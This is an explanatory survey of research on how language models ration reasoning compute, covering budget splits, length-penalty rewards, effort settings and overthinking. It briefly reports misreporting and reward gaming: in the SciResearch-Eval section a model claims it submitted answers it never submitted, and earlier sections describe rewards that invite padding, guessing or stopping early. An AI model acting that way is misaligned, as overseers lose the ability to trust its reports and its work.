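In real data, Zhai and colleagues found that their best split gave a single attempt to most of the easiest and most of the hardest questions, and many more to those in between. With an average budget of three attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3 made only one attempt at 69 per cent of the maths questions. Going from one attempt to a vote among sixteen raised accuracy by 7.2 points on medium questions, 5.2 on easier ones and 2.9 on harder ones.

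They did not test the second half, and neither did the other work discussed below. Almost all of that work weights every question equally. A service built that way would give no compute to a patient's hard, urgent question, because several easy questions would gain more from the same compute. The service at least needs to tell users when it has not attempted their question. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, suggest a default reply such as "I don't know".

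### When the first units gain nothing

Picking the largest gain each time works only if each unit of compute adds less than the one before. Voting doesn't meet this condition, because a second vote can't outvote the first. DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8 per cent on the maths questions with one attempt and 51.7 per cent with two. A program that checked only the gain from the next attempt would stop after one, just as the manager in the tornado example would never run the first simulation. The argmax form avoids this problem because it compares whole budgets, such as one attempt against four.

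A single chain of thought has the same problem. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the token limit for a small maths model and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, staying near zero up to a threshold, then climbing steeply, then flattening. They model the value of t tokens as zero up to a threshold τ and as α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) beyond it, where α sets how fast the value climbs and β sets how soon it levels off and declines.

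For a given price λ, their program finds the length at which the slope of this curve equals λ. Because the tokens before τ also cost money, it then checks whether the value of the whole chain is at least λ times its length. If not, the question gets no tokens, which Wan and colleagues call rational abandonment.

Their program predicts each question's threshold from its text. With an average of 256 tokens per question, it raised accuracy from 3.0 to 14.6 per cent on a balanced mix of maths questions, and from 9.0 to 33.0 per cent on a mostly easy mix. With 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on the balanced mix and did not improve on the easy mix. A much cruder program, which kept only the questions with the shortest predicted solutions, scored 14.2 per cent on the balanced mix at 256 tokens. Most of the benefit evidently came from dropping questions with long predicted solutions,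 and very little from the exact shape of the curve.

### Predicting the gain from the question

In the six-attempt example, the company knew each chance of success. In practice, it has to estimate them, using less compute than the estimates save.

Damani and colleagues showed early on that a program can learn to divide a limited budget among questions. They ran a model many times on thousands of training questions and measured how much each extra attempt helped. They then trained a predictor to estimate those gains from the model's internal state after it read the question but before it wrote anything. A second program assigned attempts one at a time, always to the question with the largest predicted gain.

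The savings differed a lot by subject. On maths, the method matched equal division with 25 to 50 per cent fewer attempts, once the average budget was at least eight attempts per question. On ordinary chat, where a learned scoring model rated the answers, it saved 0 to 10 per cent. On code, it did clearly better than equal division below eight attempts per question, but worse at high budgets.

Code caused trouble because the model had no chance of solving half the problems. If the predictor gives such a problem a 1 per cent chance instead of zero, the problem looks like a good use of a large budget, because the predicted gain from another attempt hardly falls however many have failed. In the earlier example, with 23 attempts instead of six, the same rule gives two to the easy question, ten to the medium one and eleven to the hard one. If the hard question is really impossible, nearly half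 the budget is wasted. Damani and colleagues reduced this waste by grouping questions with similar predictions and giving every question in a group the same number of attempts. That version beat equal division on code at every budget.

Other ways of getting the estimates take less compute. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear probe on a model's internal state. The probe takes less compute than writing one token. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on maths, using either kind of estimate to divide the budget worked better than dividing it equally. Asking is risky with other models, though. On hard competition maths, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was further from its true success rate, by squared error, than random numbers would have been.

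### Learning from the attempts themselves

A program can also divide the budget using results as they come in, instead of predictions. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a gambler learns how well each machine pays only by playing it. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2026) treats each question as a machine. In each round, its program makes one attempt at every remaining question, scores the answers, and drops any question whose answer scores above a set threshold. It stops when the budget runs out.

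In the six-attempt example, this gives 1.66 expected solutions. That is more than the 1.52 from equal division, even though the program starts with no information about the questions, but less than the 1.75 from a fixed split based on the true chances. A company that knew the chances and also checked each answer as it arrived could always make its next attempt on the unsolved question it was most likely to solve. It would then expect 1.84 solutions, more than from either knowing the chances or checking answers alone.

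Zuo and Zhu prove that the number of attempts their program needs to solve every question with high probability grows with the sum of 1/p over the questions, where p is the chance that one attempt solves the question. For equal division, it grows with the number of questions times 1/p for the hardest one. With 100 questions whose chances are 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, the sum is about 519 and the product is 10,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the checker is right and that every question is solvable.

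On MATH-500, a standard maths test, Llama-3.1-8B did better when compute was divided unequally among the questions. With an average of eight attempts per question, it found at least one right answer for 11.1 percentage points more of the questions than under equal division, which needed nearly four times the compute to catch up. On code, a small DeepSeek model gained 10 points at the same budget. A version of the method for live traffic, which handles questions one by one and caps the attempts at each, did about as well as the version that sees the whole batch.

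Impossible questions are a problem here too, because nothing makes the program stop working on them. On the maths questions that a very small model had failed 16 times, the basic program did poorly. Zuo and Zhu did better by favouring questions whose answers varied most. The model's replies to impossible questions tended to be incomplete or badly formatted, and so didn't vary much. That may be true only of small models, since a stronger model can give wrong answers that are fluent and varied.

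A follow-up, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), changes the prompts for later attempts as well as the number of attempts. Once the program has solved some questions, it puts their answers into the prompts for similar unsolved ones. In a trial on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, prompts built this way raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts from 85.9 to 87.9 per cent. But GPQA is multiple choice, so guessing alone would score highly on this measure.

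### Imitating the best split

Zhai and colleagues combine the compute penalty λ with a predictor. They collected 48 answers to each of 200 questions from the maths benchmark MATH and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts. They then found the λ that met the budget and recorded the best number of attempts for each question at that λ. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict that number from 16 simple features, such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and how uncertain the model is in a single low-compute call. The classifier adds less than 1 per cent to the compute used for answering.

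With an average budget of two attempts per question, this policy scored 56.2 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 51.7 per cent for equal division and 57.1 per cent for the best possible split. With a budget of three, Zhai and colleagues report a gain of 5.8 points over equal division. This overstates the policy's advantage, because equal division had no three-attempt option and used only two. A random split that used the full budget scored 53.4 per cent, and the policy beat it by 4.1 points.

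It is less clear how well the classifier would do on new questions. In the main results, it chose the same number of attempts as the best split 91 to 99 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison of classifiers, it did so 82 per cent of the time, while a classifier that gave every question a single attempt matched the best split 75 per cent of the time. The data for that comparison contained each question nine times, under different models and budgets, so the classifier had probably seen most of its test questions in training, with a different model or budget.

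Studies of uneven splits also run a more general risk of overstating the gain. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) examined programs that plan delivery routes by generating many routes and keeping the shortest. A common way of estimating the benefit of an uneven split overstated it by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, because the optimiser picked out questions that had looked promising by luck. The same could easily happen with Zhai and colleagues' data, where the accuracy of a sixteen-way vote is estimated from only three votes per question.

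Bae also found that the benefit depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty rather than on their average difficulty. On similar problems, an uneven split closed at most 2.5 per cent of the gap to a near-perfect route. On a deliberately mixed set, it closed 12 to 13 per cent for the two programs that struggled with the unfamiliar problems. Damani and colleagues' chat results fit this pattern. When they kept only the requests whose answers varied most or least in quality, the saving rose from at most 10 per cent to between 25 and 40 per cent. A company whose users all ask much the same kind of question therefore has little reason to build a system that divides compute unevenly.

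### Questions without a checker

Most of the large gains above depend on a way to recognise right answers. Damani and colleagues checked maths against known answers and code with test programs, and they acknowledge that such checkers will generally not be available. Zuo and Zhu's program needs a score after every attempt. Zhai and colleagues' system needs right answers only to train the classifier, because it picks its final answer by vote.

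The best split changes when there is no checker. Suppose the company in the six-attempt example has to rely on a majority vote, and the wrong attempts at each question all give the same wrong answer. More attempts at the medium question now make a correct result less likely, because the wrong answer is more common than the right one. One attempt is right 30 per cent of the time, a vote among three 22 per cent and a vote among five 16 per cent. The old split of two, four and none would give 1.12 expected solutions, less than the 1.21 from equal division. The best split is now five attempts at the easy question and one at the medium one, which gives 1.29.

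Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe this as a gap between coverage and selection. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one right attempt, keeps rising with more attempts. Selection stops improving once the vote settles, which they find happens within a few dozen attempts. After that, more attempts only add votes to a wrong majority answer, making that answer look more trustworthy than it is.

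Zuo and Zhu's own results show this gap. For a very small Llama model with an average of 16 attempts, their method raised coverage by 10.7 points, but raised the share of questions where the system picked a right answer by only 2.5 points. They also tested a version with no scoring model, which stops attempting a question once more than half its answers agree. This version gained 3.3 points on AIME25, a maths competition with only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to one extra question on average.

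Open-ended requests, such as advice or an explanation, don't have a final answer to count in a vote. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) instead grouped up to 64 replies by meaning and returned the most typical reply from the largest group. With three small models, voting raised maths accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points, but grouping raised scores on open-ended requests by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, as rated by another model.

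The reason was that nearly all 64 replies meant the same thing, so there was little to choose between. Ahmed and Elafifi trace this to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The same model without that training gave varied replies, while a larger model with it gave replies that were just as uniform. Making word choice more random didn't help, and it lowered quality by 0.64 points overall. They tested no model above seven billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

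A learned scoring model can stand in for the checker. *AdaBoN* (2025) makes a few attempts at every prompt, then uses their scores to divide the rest of the budget. In a worked example with two prompts and an average of 25 attempts each, this approach had an expected score of 1.87 out of 2, against 1.72 for equal division. But the scoring model can give a wrong answer a high score. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out the shared-budget problem in a similar form, warns that if the checker makes errors, the measured gain may not reflect a gain in correctness. The company would then be directing its compute to the questions where high scores are easiest to get.

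## How are models taught to choose how long to think?

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach a model how long to think. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When DeepSeek trained R1, the score depended only on the final answer and its format. The content of the reasoning didn't count, as Raschka points out, and the model still learned to work through problems and correct itself. But a score like that doesn't penalize longer thinking, so it doesn't train the model to stop once it is probably right. To teach a model to ration its thinking, a developer has to add a penalty for longer thinking to the reward.

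### Paying for thoughts that help

De Sabbata and colleagues based their reward on the value-of-computation formula. Their method, Rational Metareasoning, scores a chain of thought like this:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

- x is the question, y is the correct answer, and z is the chain of thought.
- π(y | z, x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer after the question and the chain.
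- π(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct answer after the question alone.
- l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is the price of each token, which they set at 0.1.

The first two terms measure how much the chain helped. Unlike an agent in the original theory, the training program has the answer and scores the chain afterwards, so the model must learn to predict which thoughts will help. The model computes both probabilities itself, so the method needs no separate scoring model.

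Training runs in rounds. The model writes four chains for each question, and the program calculates their rewards. It discards the chains that score below the average for that question and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The resulting model writes the chains for the next round. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, starting with 1,024 questions and building up to 4,096.

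Suppose the model would give the right answer with a probability of 0.2 without thinking, and it writes these four chains:

| Tokens in the chain | Probability of the right answer afterwards | Gain | Cost | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.2 | −0.28 | kept |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 3.0 | −1.61 | kept |
| 40 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 4.0 | −4.69 | discarded |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 6.0 | −4.44 | discarded |

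The average reward is −2.76, so the program discards the longest chain even though it leads to the right answer most reliably. At this penalty per token, ten more tokens must multiply the probability of the right answer by about 2.7 to keep the reward from falling. All four rewards are negative, so under the original theory the model should have answered at once. The program keeps two of the chains anyway, because it compares chains only with each other. Unless one of the four is empty, the model learns to shorten its chain for such a question rather than skip it.

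De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any chain leading to a right answer, whatever its length. With Llama-3.1-8B, average output fell from 215 to 146 tokens (32 per cent), while average accuracy on their rescaled measure rose from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent. With Llama-3.2-3B, output fell by 23 per cent and accuracy rose from 47.4 to 50.1 per cent. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap for both models, so the safest reading is that they did about as well with fewer tokens.

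To see whether the models had learned to adapt, they separated the questions a model could answer without thinking from those it couldn't. The 3B model's chains were 44 per cent shorter than STaR's on the easy questions and 26 per cent shorter on the hard ones, which is consistent with the theory. But the 8B model's chains were 31 per cent shorter on both, so it had learned to write less but showed no sign of being more selective than STaR. On a general-knowledge test that was not part of the training, the 8B model used 28 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 40.2 to 36.4, though the intervals overlap there too.

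### One model, many prices

This method uses a single penalty per token. An adjustable effort setting needs several, and the model needs a signal for which one applies. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model from 2025, the signal is a short line in the system prompt that sets reasoning to low, medium or high. OpenAI trained the model to respond to that line but has not published the reward it used.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a full recipe. The system prompt contains an effort value from 1 to 100, and during training the model writes several responses to each question at each of a few values. The program then subtracts a length penalty from each response's reward:

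penalty = k(b) · ℓ / L, where k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

- b is the effort value, and b_min is the lowest value used in training.
- ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is a reference length.
- k₀ is the price at the lowest effort.
- τ sets how quickly the price falls. Raising the effort by τ divides the price by about 2.7.

The penalty also has a cap, beyond which further tokens do not increase it. DeepSeek offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to effort values of 50, 75 and 100. Effort values not used in training also work and produce reasoning of intermediate length.

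For its earlier V4 models, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of three modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each specialist had its own length penalty and context limit. DeepSeek then taught a single model to imitate them all, rather than averaging their weights. The new model writes a response, and at each token the training program moves the model's next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. The formula for this last stage contains no reward for right answers and no penalty for using tokens, so the final model learns how long to think from the specialists. Think Max also gets a system prompt instruction requiring the "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted".

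Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, has a continuous effort value. According to Raschka, a system message sets the value, and training penalizes each token. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* says the value can range from 0 up to but not including 1, with presets of 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for high.

Developers can also add effort settings after releasing a model. Kimi launched its K3 model in 2026 with maximum thinking as the default and promised low and high modes in later updates.

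Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, shows that a thinking budget can work without penalizing length. When the reasoning reaches the user's limit, the system stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer based on its reasoning so far. Alibaba did not train the model specifically for this. The method avoids the empty replies that a hard cap on output can cause, and brings the chain of thought closer to an anytime algorithm. But the system stops the reasoning at the same point no matter how close the model is to a solution.

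### How the price decides which questions get any thought

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a simple model of how long a response should be. As under a shared budget, thinking should continue until the marginal gain no longer justifies the extra compute. DeepSeek assumes this gain shrinks exponentially as the chain of thought gets longer.

Suppose three questions fit that assumption. Thinking can add up to 4 percentage points to the chance of solving the easy one, 60 to the medium one and 50 to the hard one. The model gets about 63 per cent of the possible gain after 500 tokens on the easy question, 2,000 on the medium one and 10,000 on the hard one. The table shows the best number of reasoning tokens for each question under three length penalties, measured in percentage points per thousand tokens.

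| Question | Possible gain | Initial gain per 1,000 tokens | Tokens at a price of 10 | Tokens at a price of 6 | Tokens at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 8 | 0 | 140 | 690 |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 2,200 | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9,200 |

The model doesn't think about a question if even the first tokens would add less to its score than the token penalty subtracts. At a penalty of 6, it thinks briefly about the easy question, where it can gain at most 4 points, and not at all about the hard one, where it could gain 50. At a penalty of 2, it thinks longest about the hard question of the three. A lower effort setting can therefore eliminate thinking on some questions as well as shorten it on others, even where a long chain would help a great deal.

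Real chains may have an even sharper cut-off, because the first tokens bring no gain below the threshold Wan and colleagues found. DeepSeek also warns that its derivation is approximate and that measured lengths may not follow it.

### Charging only for the excess

A penalty on every token pushes the model to shorten its reasoning even when it is already short. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only above a token budget, which the training program calculates separately for each input. The program sets the budget near the short end of the lengths of the model's own acceptable answers to that input. If those answers use 200, 250, 300, 600 and 900 tokens, the budget might be 250. The 600-token answer then loses some of its reward, but the 200-token answer earns nothing extra for being under the budget. When an input has too few acceptable answers to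 compare, the program applies no length penalty, which protects the hardest inputs.

Budgets can also create a perverse incentive. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides when a model should stop reasoning. With a plain penalty for going over budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions the model had not yet solved. The paper therefore adds a penalty for wrong answers given with much of the budget left. But a wrong answer then scores best when the model has used almost exactly its whole budget, which encourages the controller to waste compute on impossible questions that Wan and colleagues would abandon.

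Another way to discourage a model from using too many tokens is to give it several questions with a shared token limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the model has to solve several problems in one response, such as three problems in 5,120 tokens. There is no penalty per token, but a problem it doesn't finish earns no reward. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates how much reward the model loses when tokens used on one problem leave too few for another. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of solving the first of three problems from 50 to 70 per cent, they add about 0.07 to the expected reward. But if they leave no room for the third problem, which the model would have solved 60 per cent of the time, it loses 0.20. It loses nothing if all three solutions still fit.

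This is the shared multiplier λ used to divide a budget among many questions, except that nobody has to set it. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* reports that the method did substantially better than explicit length penalties and that the savings carried over when the model worked on one problem at a time.

### To think or not to think

Some models are trained to support a simpler choice between reasoning and answering directly. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, and the user or developer selects the mode with a flag in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4's Non-think mode also leaves the choice to the user or developer.

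A model can learn to choose for itself whether to think before answering. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites AdaptThink, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to switch between thinking and not thinking. A simple reward gives one point for a right answer and a small bonus for answering without thinking. With a bonus of 0.05, the model should think only if thinking raises its chance of being right by more than five percentage points. Training has to include enough examples of both choices, because a model that always thinks gets no training signal about how well it does without thinking.

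A model that makes a binary choice about whether to reason can skip reasoning entirely on an easy question, which the comparison among four chains in Rational Metareasoning may never allow. But the model, like a router, has to choose before it has any partial work to base the choice on.

### Solving or skipping under a total limit

Zhao and colleagues added a third choice, skipping the question. Their model takes an exam of three maths problems in a fixed order, with a limit on total tokens. It gets all the problems at the start but can't return to an earlier one. Before working on each problem, it writes a tag that either predicts the length of its solution (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512) or marks the problem as skipped.

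The first stage of training teaches the model to write these tags. The program samples several solutions to each problem, keeps the right ones and labels them with the number of tokens they used. If every sample fails, it labels the problem "skip". The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole exams with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Generation stops at the limit, and each problem earns one point if both the answer and the predicted level of token use are right.

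The table gives the average score out of 3 when the harder problems tend to come early in the exam.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| The same model after both stages | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| The same model, trained without cost tags | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

At a limit of 512 tokens, the small trained model beat two far stronger models without that training. The stronger models are old, but the result shows that being good at maths doesn't make a model good at dividing up a token budget. The cost tags helped only at 512 tokens, a limit not used in the model's training. At 1,024 tokens, the version without tags did slightly better.

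But rationing explains only part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also tested a limit of 4,096 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for three short solutions, and the trained model still scored 1.13, against 0.64 for the untrained one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from solving problems better or from giving answers in the required form.

The reward can also encourage guessing and padding. A skipped problem scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so skipping helps only if it saves tokens for a later problem. On the last problem, guessing can't lower the model's score. A right answer also scores zero if the model mispredicted how many tokens it would use, so a model that predicted 256 to 512 tokens and finished in 240 would do better to add 16 tokens of padding. The predictions matched the actual token use 87 to 92 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether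 the model predicted its length well or adjusted its length to fit the prediction.

### Length pressure by accident

Training can change how long a model thinks even when the developer didn't intend it. One cause is the way the training algorithm calculates updates. DeepSeek trained its V4 specialists with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose standard form divides each update by the length of the response, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction per token than a short one. Zhao and colleagues used a variant without this division because they wanted the length of the model's responses to depend only on the reward.

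The computers that run the training can have a similar effect. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that if unfinished responses restart from the beginning after an interruption, short ones are more likely to survive, so the model drifts towards writing less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token so that an interrupted response can resume where it stopped. For V4.1, training begins before all the responses have finished, so short ones dominate the first batches. DeepSeek can discard some of these to correct the imbalance.

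### What the rewards leave out

Nearly all these rewards give the same credit for every right answer and subtract nothing for a wrong one, so they omit the penalty L that determined whether the model in the earlier examples should answer, check or abstain. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model has to answer, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 + L times as much. With L = 9, the hard question in the price table would initially gain 50 points per thousand tokens instead of 5. At a price of 10, it would then deserve about 16,000 tokens of thought instead of none.

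A user who knows the stakes can partly make up for this by choosing a higher effort setting. In DeepSeek's recipe, however, higher effort only reduces the penalty for using tokens. The penalty for a wrong answer stays the same, so higher effort adds no incentive for the model to answer "I don't know."

The rewards also give no credit for a readable record of the reasoning. A sentence that states an assumption may help someone check the work without making the right answer more likely, but a penalty on every token treats it the same as a pointless repetition of equal length. With the penalty De Sabbata and colleagues use, a 20-token sentence has to multiply the probability of the right answer by more than seven to raise the reward. A penalty that applies only above a token budget is gentler, because a chain already within the budget gains nothing from losing another sentence. How length penalties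 affect oversight in practice is a separate question.

De Sabbata and colleagues point out that their reward could include any property a developer can measure, and that an agent's reward would need to penalize tool use. DeepSeek has done something similar for teams of V4.1 agents that work in parallel, penalizing them for estimated elapsed time. The estimate combines the tokens they write and the time their tools take along the slowest chain of dependent steps. The stakes of a user's question are usually harder to measure than elapsed time, and a training program that scores answers to maths problems has no natural source of information about them.

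### Why a higher setting can do worse on a particular question

Training raises the average reward over many questions, and the same network answers all of them. Suppose an update raises the success rate at high effort by 10 points on nine of ten questions and lowers it by 20 points on the tenth. The average rises by 7 points, so training favours the update, although anyone who asks the tenth question is worse off.

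DeepSeek's recipe also never compares effort levels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that training subtracts from each response's reward the average for responses to the same question at the same effort level. If the model solves a question 90 per cent of the time at effort 50 and 70 per cent of the time at effort 100, training still encourages the right answers at each level. But the reward does not reflect the model's lower accuracy at the higher level.

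Unlike an ideal agent, a language model can't simply set aside what it has written. At high effort, where tokens are penalized less, it has more chances to find a mistake but also more chances to abandon a right answer.

A developer could add a training term that penalises the model when high effort does worse than low effort on the same question. This would make such failures less likely but wouldn't eliminate them, because each response is partly random and a single run at high effort can fail where one at low effort succeeded. Thinking Machines tells developers that larger effort values don't guarantee higher accuracy on every sample. When DeepSeek tested V4.1 as a coding agent, it found dips in accuracy at some intermediate settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models tested failed some terminal tasks at their highest effort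 that they had solved at their lowest.

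## When does more thinking improve answers, and when does it make them worse?

As a model thinks for longer, its accuracy on a test can rise, stay flat or fall. Which of these happens depends on the task, the model and the limits the tester sets, because a model that thinks at length may reach those limits before it answers.

### Rising curves

One of the steepest recent curves comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), which asked agents to work out how well a virtual sample conducts heat, stores it and loses it to the air. The agent gets one set of measurements, can design four more experiments, and has a simulator to fit to the results. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacks some of the sample's physics, such as a glued joint that impedes the heat. In one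 example, such a simulator fits the data almost perfectly but gives a conductivity 12 per cent too low.

The score for each range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better, and a narrow range that misses the answer scores far worse than a wide one that contains it. The table shows the results for the 38 tasks with missing physics.

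| Model and effort | Typical tokens written | Ranges containing the truth | Score against the model's default | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium (default) | 3,500 | 62% | – | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 5,100 | 76% | 2.9 times better | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 47,200 | 97% | 28 times better | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 75,700 | 93% | 23 times better | $2.96 |
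| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 2,800 | 80% | 12 times worse | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 4,100 | 85% | 5.5 times worse | $0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 20,800 | 99% | – | $1.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 98,300 | 98% | 1.4 times worse | $5.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,300 | 94% | – | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 19,200 | 100% | 2.1 times better | $3.10 |

Opus 5.5 improves most between high and xhigh, but that step also takes by far the most tokens. Going from medium to high adds 14 percentage points for 1,600 tokens, or nearly 9 points per thousand, while going from high to xhigh adds 21 points for 42,000 tokens, or about half a point per thousand. The second step may still be worth the extra $1.26 per run if an engineer is going to design a chip's cooling around the result.

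The extra thinking helped Opus recognise what was wrong. It named the missing physics in 35 per cent of runs at medium effort, 65 per cent at high and 92 per cent at xhigh. Its scores also improved on control tasks where the simulator was adequate, so it wasn't simply reporting wider ranges everywhere.

The dip at max comes mostly from the test's token cap. Weston and colleagues limited each run to 600,000 input tokens, and long reasoning used these up quickly because it was counted again at every turn. At max, 33 of Opus's 198 runs reached the cap and ended without a submitted answer, though in 16 of them Opus wrote that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues reran those 33 with twice the cap, the share of ranges containing the truth rose to 99 per cent. Fable 5.2 reached the original cap in 60 of its 66 runs at max, so its slight decline there is weak evidence on whether the thinking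 itself did harm.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, showed no detectable gain from more thinking at their highest settings. Gemma wrote about ten times as many tokens at that setting, but the other two wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as many, so the results for those two don't show what much longer reasoning would do. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote about 70,000 tokens by default, nearly as many as Opus at max, but only 38 per cent of its ranges contained the true value.

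Astra got 94 per cent right with 3,300 tokens because it chose better experiments. It often heated the sample gently, which makes some of the missing physics almost irrelevant, and then based its answer on the data the simulator could explain. Opus at max rarely did this. It mostly ran the same kinds of experiments as before and got better at deciding which results to trust. So how much thinking a problem needs depends partly on how good the model's approach is.

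### Flat curves

A model's score can stay flat as effort increases because it already gets full marks. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could revive broken software and rebuild industrial programs from their specifications. They ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two of the rebuilding tasks, the core of a business accounting system and a two-dimensional drawing engine. Opus passed every check on both at every level.

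The drawing engine did cost about 2.3 times as much at max effort as at low effort ($15.93 compared with $6.95). The accounting system's cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79, and its time from about three and a half minutes to 24. Low effort is the better choice for a job known in advance to be like these two.

But Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter. Opus already had full marks at the default setting, so more effort could raise the cost but not the score. They had picked the drawing engine because its score of 29 out of 31 seemed to leave some room for improvement. When the score stayed at 29 at all five effort levels, they examined the two failures and found that both were mistakes in their own grading program. If a model fails in exactly the same way however long it thinks, the test may be wrong.

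More thinking can also add little accuracy when there is plenty of room to improve. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) examines agents that trace a system failure to its root cause. Raising the effort level made the agents investigate more and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but improved the accuracy of their first answer by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Switching from OpenAI's Luna model to the stronger Sol added 14 to 18 points, and the agents made fewer queries.

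The extra effort turned up some useful evidence, since in two to five more cases out of a hundred the agents examined the part of the system that had caused the failure. But most of the added queries didn't change the answer, so they were worth nothing by the value-of-computation test. For this kind of work, a developer would do better to spend money on a stronger model than on a higher effort setting.

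### Falling curves

Overthinking here means reasoning for so long that the answer gets worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke overthinking and tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the forced version, the prompt gave a thinking budget and told the model to use all of it, or they chose one of OpenAI's effort levels. In the natural version, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times, and they ranked the five answers by the length of their reasoning, then compared accuracy at each rank across all the questions.

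**Counting with distractors.** The prompt for the simplest task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, or irrelevant pieces of code, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two.

Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but its accuracy fell as its reasoning got longer, to about 85 to 90 per cent with the probability sentences and about 80 per cent with the code. DeepSeek R1 fell much further, from 70 to 30 per cent with five distractors, but only in the natural version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the probability questions. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues could read, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

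Familiar wording could also mislead a model. One question gives a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room of n people share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to solve the famous birthday problem instead. Here, adding distractors often raised accuracy, most of all for o3, probably because the distractors made the famous problem harder to recognise.

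**Misleading features.** In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with grades. Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly, and its errors grew. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with forced reasoning.

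The problem largely went away when the prompt included eight or sixteen other students with their grades. The models found the most similar students and used them as a guide. Predictions improved for every model, and longer reasoning no longer made them worse for any model except o3-mini. A developer who has a few solved cases can therefore add them to the prompt, which may help more than changing the thinking budget.

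**Logic puzzles.** Gema and colleagues also used 200 puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. In the natural version, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. In short answers, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in long ones they tried many possibilities and kept doubting their earlier deductions. In the forced version, accuracy rose overall with longer thinking for four models, including all three Claude models, and showed no clear trend for the other five.

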